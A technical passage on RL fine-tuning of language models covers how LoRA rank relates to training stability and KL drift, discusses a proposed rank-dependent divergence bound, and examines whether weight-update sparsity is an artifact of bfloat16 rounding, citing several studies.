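PPO's token-level advantages do not multiply the limit by the number of tokens. The value model computes its predictions from the text and what it learned from earlier rewards, so the final score is the only new information. An exception is a value model that starts from the reward model's weights, as InstructGPT's did, because those weights contain information about the reward model that did not come from its scores. Separate rewards for segments or reasoning steps also raise the limit.

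Counting bits also does not show how large a change the network needs. One bit can specify whether the policy should answer in French or English, but a rank-1 correction may not be able to make the switch, and training may not find it even if one can. The figure of two bits per weight comes from very long training on artificial data containing a known amount of information. The experiments are stronger evidence for low ranks than the bit-counting argument is.

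### Failures at high rank

A higher rank than necessary can ruin training, so capacity is not all that matters. Kazakov and Javat (2026) describe such a case in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, using automatic checks of the answer and the format and no KL penalty.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
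|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed. Doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 cut accuracy at rank 64 from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second seed gave nearly the same figures. Each run made one pass through the problems, so a larger batch also meant fewer updates. At a batch size of 256, even rank 8 reached only 20.3%, but it was still improving steadily when the run ended, while ranks of 64 and above had never begun to learn. Sampling 16 responses per problem instead of 8 raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

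Thinking Machines Lab saw no such failure at rank 128 with the same base model. Part of the reason may be that it tuned the learning rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks. Kazakov and Javat's recipe also seems to have been close to unstable for every method. Thinking Machines Lab kept its learning rate constant throughout training. When Kazakov and Javat did the same at a batch size of 64, all their runs collapsed immediately, so they raised the rate gradually at the start and lowered it afterwards. They accept that tuning for each rank could move the point of failure, which they attribute to the whole training recipe, not to a fixed rank threshold.

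The cause is still unknown. Dividing by r keeps the first updates about equal in size, so larger initial steps are not an obvious explanation. Kazakov and Javat also measured each update's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the change. It was 13.8 at rank 64, which worked, and 9.7 and 18.0 at ranks 128 and 256, which both failed.

*Structure Over Scale* recommends adapters with more built-in structure, such as DoRA, which trains the size and direction of each column of weights separately, and QuanTA, which builds the correction from a chain of small tensors. An earlier abstract said that such adapters "consistently outperform" both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The later version reports averages over three seeds of 74.4% for DoRA, 75.1% for QuanTA and 73.2% for full fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, and concludes only that the adapters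 are competitive. The evidence for DoRA's stability is also weaker than it appears, because the tests stopped at rank 64, where ordinary LoRA still worked at the same batch size. The evidence for QuanTA's stability is stronger, since it reached 65.8% at the largest batch size.

In both studies, LoRA at ranks up to 32 did about as well as full fine-tuning, and the bit count gives little reason to use a higher rank.

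### Does LoRA limit drift?

Sun and colleagues suggested in 2023 that LoRA might make the KL penalty unnecessary. Unlike the two studies above, theirs used a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained adapters with about 0.2% as many weights as LLaMA 7B and measured how often a pool of language-model judges preferred the policy's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

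| Training | Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 37.0 |
| PPO, all weights (published AlpacaFarm model) | K1, with negative values set to zero | 46.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | K1, with negative values set to zero | 47.5 |
| PPO, LoRA | K1 | 46.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | K3 | 49.0 |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |
| PPO, LoRA | None | 48.2 |

The LoRA model slightly outperformed the published model, but it trained for 100 steps, while the published model trained for the equivalent of 40. Removing the penalty did no harm. Sun and colleagues proposed that LoRA itself restrains the policy, since most of the original weights stay fixed. They also found that PPO made the model's answers less factual and that LoRA largely prevented this.

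They acknowledge that they did not run full fine-tuning without the penalty, the control that would test the idea. If that had also done well, LoRA would not explain the result. The penalty may have been too weak to matter, because β was only 0.02. Even K3 in the reward, which made training collapse at higher values of β in Shah and colleagues' experiments, gave one of the best results here.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, but they used school mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and a model with only 1 billion parameters, Gemma 3 1B. The table gives the average reward over the last 50 of 300 training steps.

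| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |

KL divergence from the reference model was about ten times smaller in both LoRA runs than in the corresponding full fine-tuning runs. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affected drift more than the penalty did. However, all four runs used the same learning rate. If the best learning rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, a rate that was low for LoRA could have been far too high for full fine-tuning. The learning rate alone might then explain both the extra drift and the collapse. The comparison also used only one random seed.

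In further runs on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the divergence grew about tenfold from the lowest ranks to the highest. When Rottman and colleagues dropped the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over ranks, changed by no more than 1.5 points, and training time fell by about 5% to 11%.

*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) had found the same relation between rank and divergence in supervised fine-tuning but described it as a drawback. Models with low-rank adapters stayed closer to the original because they had learned less from the new data, which is a problem when the goal is to remove bias or toxic behaviour. A small divergence can therefore mean either that the model avoided unnecessary changes or that it learned too little. Comparing rewards at equal divergence, as Gao and colleagues did for the KL penalty, would help to distinguish these cases.

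### A bound that depends on rank

Rottman and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the divergence:

KL ≤ μ × e^μ, where μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖ × ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ × ‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank, k is the number of inputs to the layer, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting values, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes training makes to them. ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix M can stretch a vector. The limit grows with r.

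The proof covers a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, trained by plain gradient descent. It assumes that both matrices start with random values, but B normally starts at zero. In a real network, a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. Rottman and colleagues present the result as intuition, not as a prediction for language models.

Even as intuition, the theorem is weak support for an effect of rank, so the evidence that higher ranks drift further comes from the experiments. The √r comes from an unnecessarily loose inequality. The proof bounds the length of Mv by √r × ‖M‖ × ‖v‖, but ‖M‖ × ‖v‖ is already a valid bound and has no r in it. The paper's expanded version of the limit is written in terms of the learning rate and the number of steps. For matrices 2,048 wide, the learning rate and step count used in the experiments, and a gradient limit of 0.01,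 it comes to about 2,600 nats at rank 4, ignoring constant factors, which is thousands of times the measured divergence.

### How small weight changes alter behaviour

The rank of a weight change limits its form but not its size. Even a change that is small in every weight can have a large effect. Suppose one output of a layer is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and training changes every weight by 0.0005. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.0005 × √4,096 ≈ 0.03. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output moves by 0.0005 × 4,096 ≈ 2.05.

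Suppose this output is the difference between the logits of two tokens that were equally likely. The favoured token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first case and to 0.89 in the second. Training tends to produce the second kind of change, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input. For a single token position, such a change has rank 1, so even a rank-1 LoRA adapter can make it.

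Small changes in token log-probabilities add up over a response. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 500-token response by 0.02, the whole response becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Changing one early token can have a similar effect, for example when the response begins with a refusal instead of an answer.

A low rank does not guarantee stability. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with PiSSA at the same ranks on automatically checked math problems. PiSSA is a LoRA variant whose adapter starts from the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly. It gave no clear gain over LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable.

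### How many weights full fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it may leave most of the saved values the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the models had learned directly from preferences through DPO and similar methods, while others, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had learned from rewards based on automatic checks.

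The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and their average rank was above 99% of the maximum. A LoRA update, by contrast, has low rank but can alter every entry in a matrix. Even a rank-1 update can alter all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, whereas altering only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal gives a change of full rank. The high rank does not show that LoRA is unsuitable, because most of the directions in the change may contribute very little, and rounding alone can turn a low-rank change into one of nearly full rank.

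Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that change is enough. They trained a model fully, recorded which weights had changed, and then retrained from the same starting point on the same data, updating only those weights. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an algorithm that uses a process reward model. Training the subset gave an average score of 41.9% with DPO, compared with 40.3% for full training, and 72.2% with PRIME, compared with 69.8%. The two final models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, counting values within 0.00001 of each other as equal. They agreed on all weights with a tolerance of 0.0001, but a tolerance that wide may hide much of what training changed.

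Training only this subset of weights does not yet save compute, because finding the subset required a full training run. Subsets from other runs are only a partial guide, because two DPO runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

### Updates hidden by rounding

The main objection to these counts is that the saved weights are too coarse to show small updates. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose a weight starts exactly on one of these values and training moves it by 0.000001 in the same direction fifty times. The total change, 0.00005, is less than half the gap, so the saved weight rounds back to its starting value. After 62 steps, it would round to the next value.

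The small steps accumulate in the 32-bit copy of each weight, so they are not lost during training. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many bfloat16 values changed at each step while training five models on automatically checked mathematics. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. A single step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to reliably change its bfloat16 value, and most steps are smaller at typical learning rates for reinforcement learning. *AuroraRL* (2026) found a similar proportion in Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32 bits also changed in bfloat16.

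Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run were never touched. The dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured make this unlikely. The tolerance of 0.00001 adds further error. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are only about 0.000008 apart, so a weight of that size could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with a test that adapts to the size of each weight. Between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning on automatic checks, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. One of the lowest figures, 38%, came from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps, which fits the idea that small steps accumulate. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that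 the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits, but performance did not improve.

Rounding also makes the subset experiment less surprising. The policy computes its outputs with bfloat16 weights, so an update that never crosses a rounding boundary has no effect on them. Freezing weights whose rounded values would have ended up the same should change little, except where a value moved and later moved back. The experiment still shows that updating those weights was unnecessary for that run, but it doesn't show that training had left them alone. LoRA avoids the problem during training by storing its correction separately. If a developer later merges the adapter into bfloat16 weights, small entries of the correction can be lost to rounding.

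Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation. When they compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. When they scrambled a layer's weights without changing what the model computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model makes updates favor certain weights and that rounding only makes the pattern more visible. But small weights cross rounding boundaries more easily, and runs from the same starting point have the same small weights, so rounding could also produce overlap. Scrambling a layer changes which of its weights are small, so this experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

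Their theory led to a way of choosing weights without first doing a full training run. They froze the large weights that matter most to each matrix's strongest directions and trained the rest, about 70%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way moved away from its starting point at almost the same rate as under full fine-tuning and reached similar accuracy. Training only the weights tied to the strongest directions gave the worst results. At 16 bytes for a trained weight and 2 for a frozen one, training 70% of the weights would take only about 26% less memory than training all of them, while LoRA takes almost 88% less.
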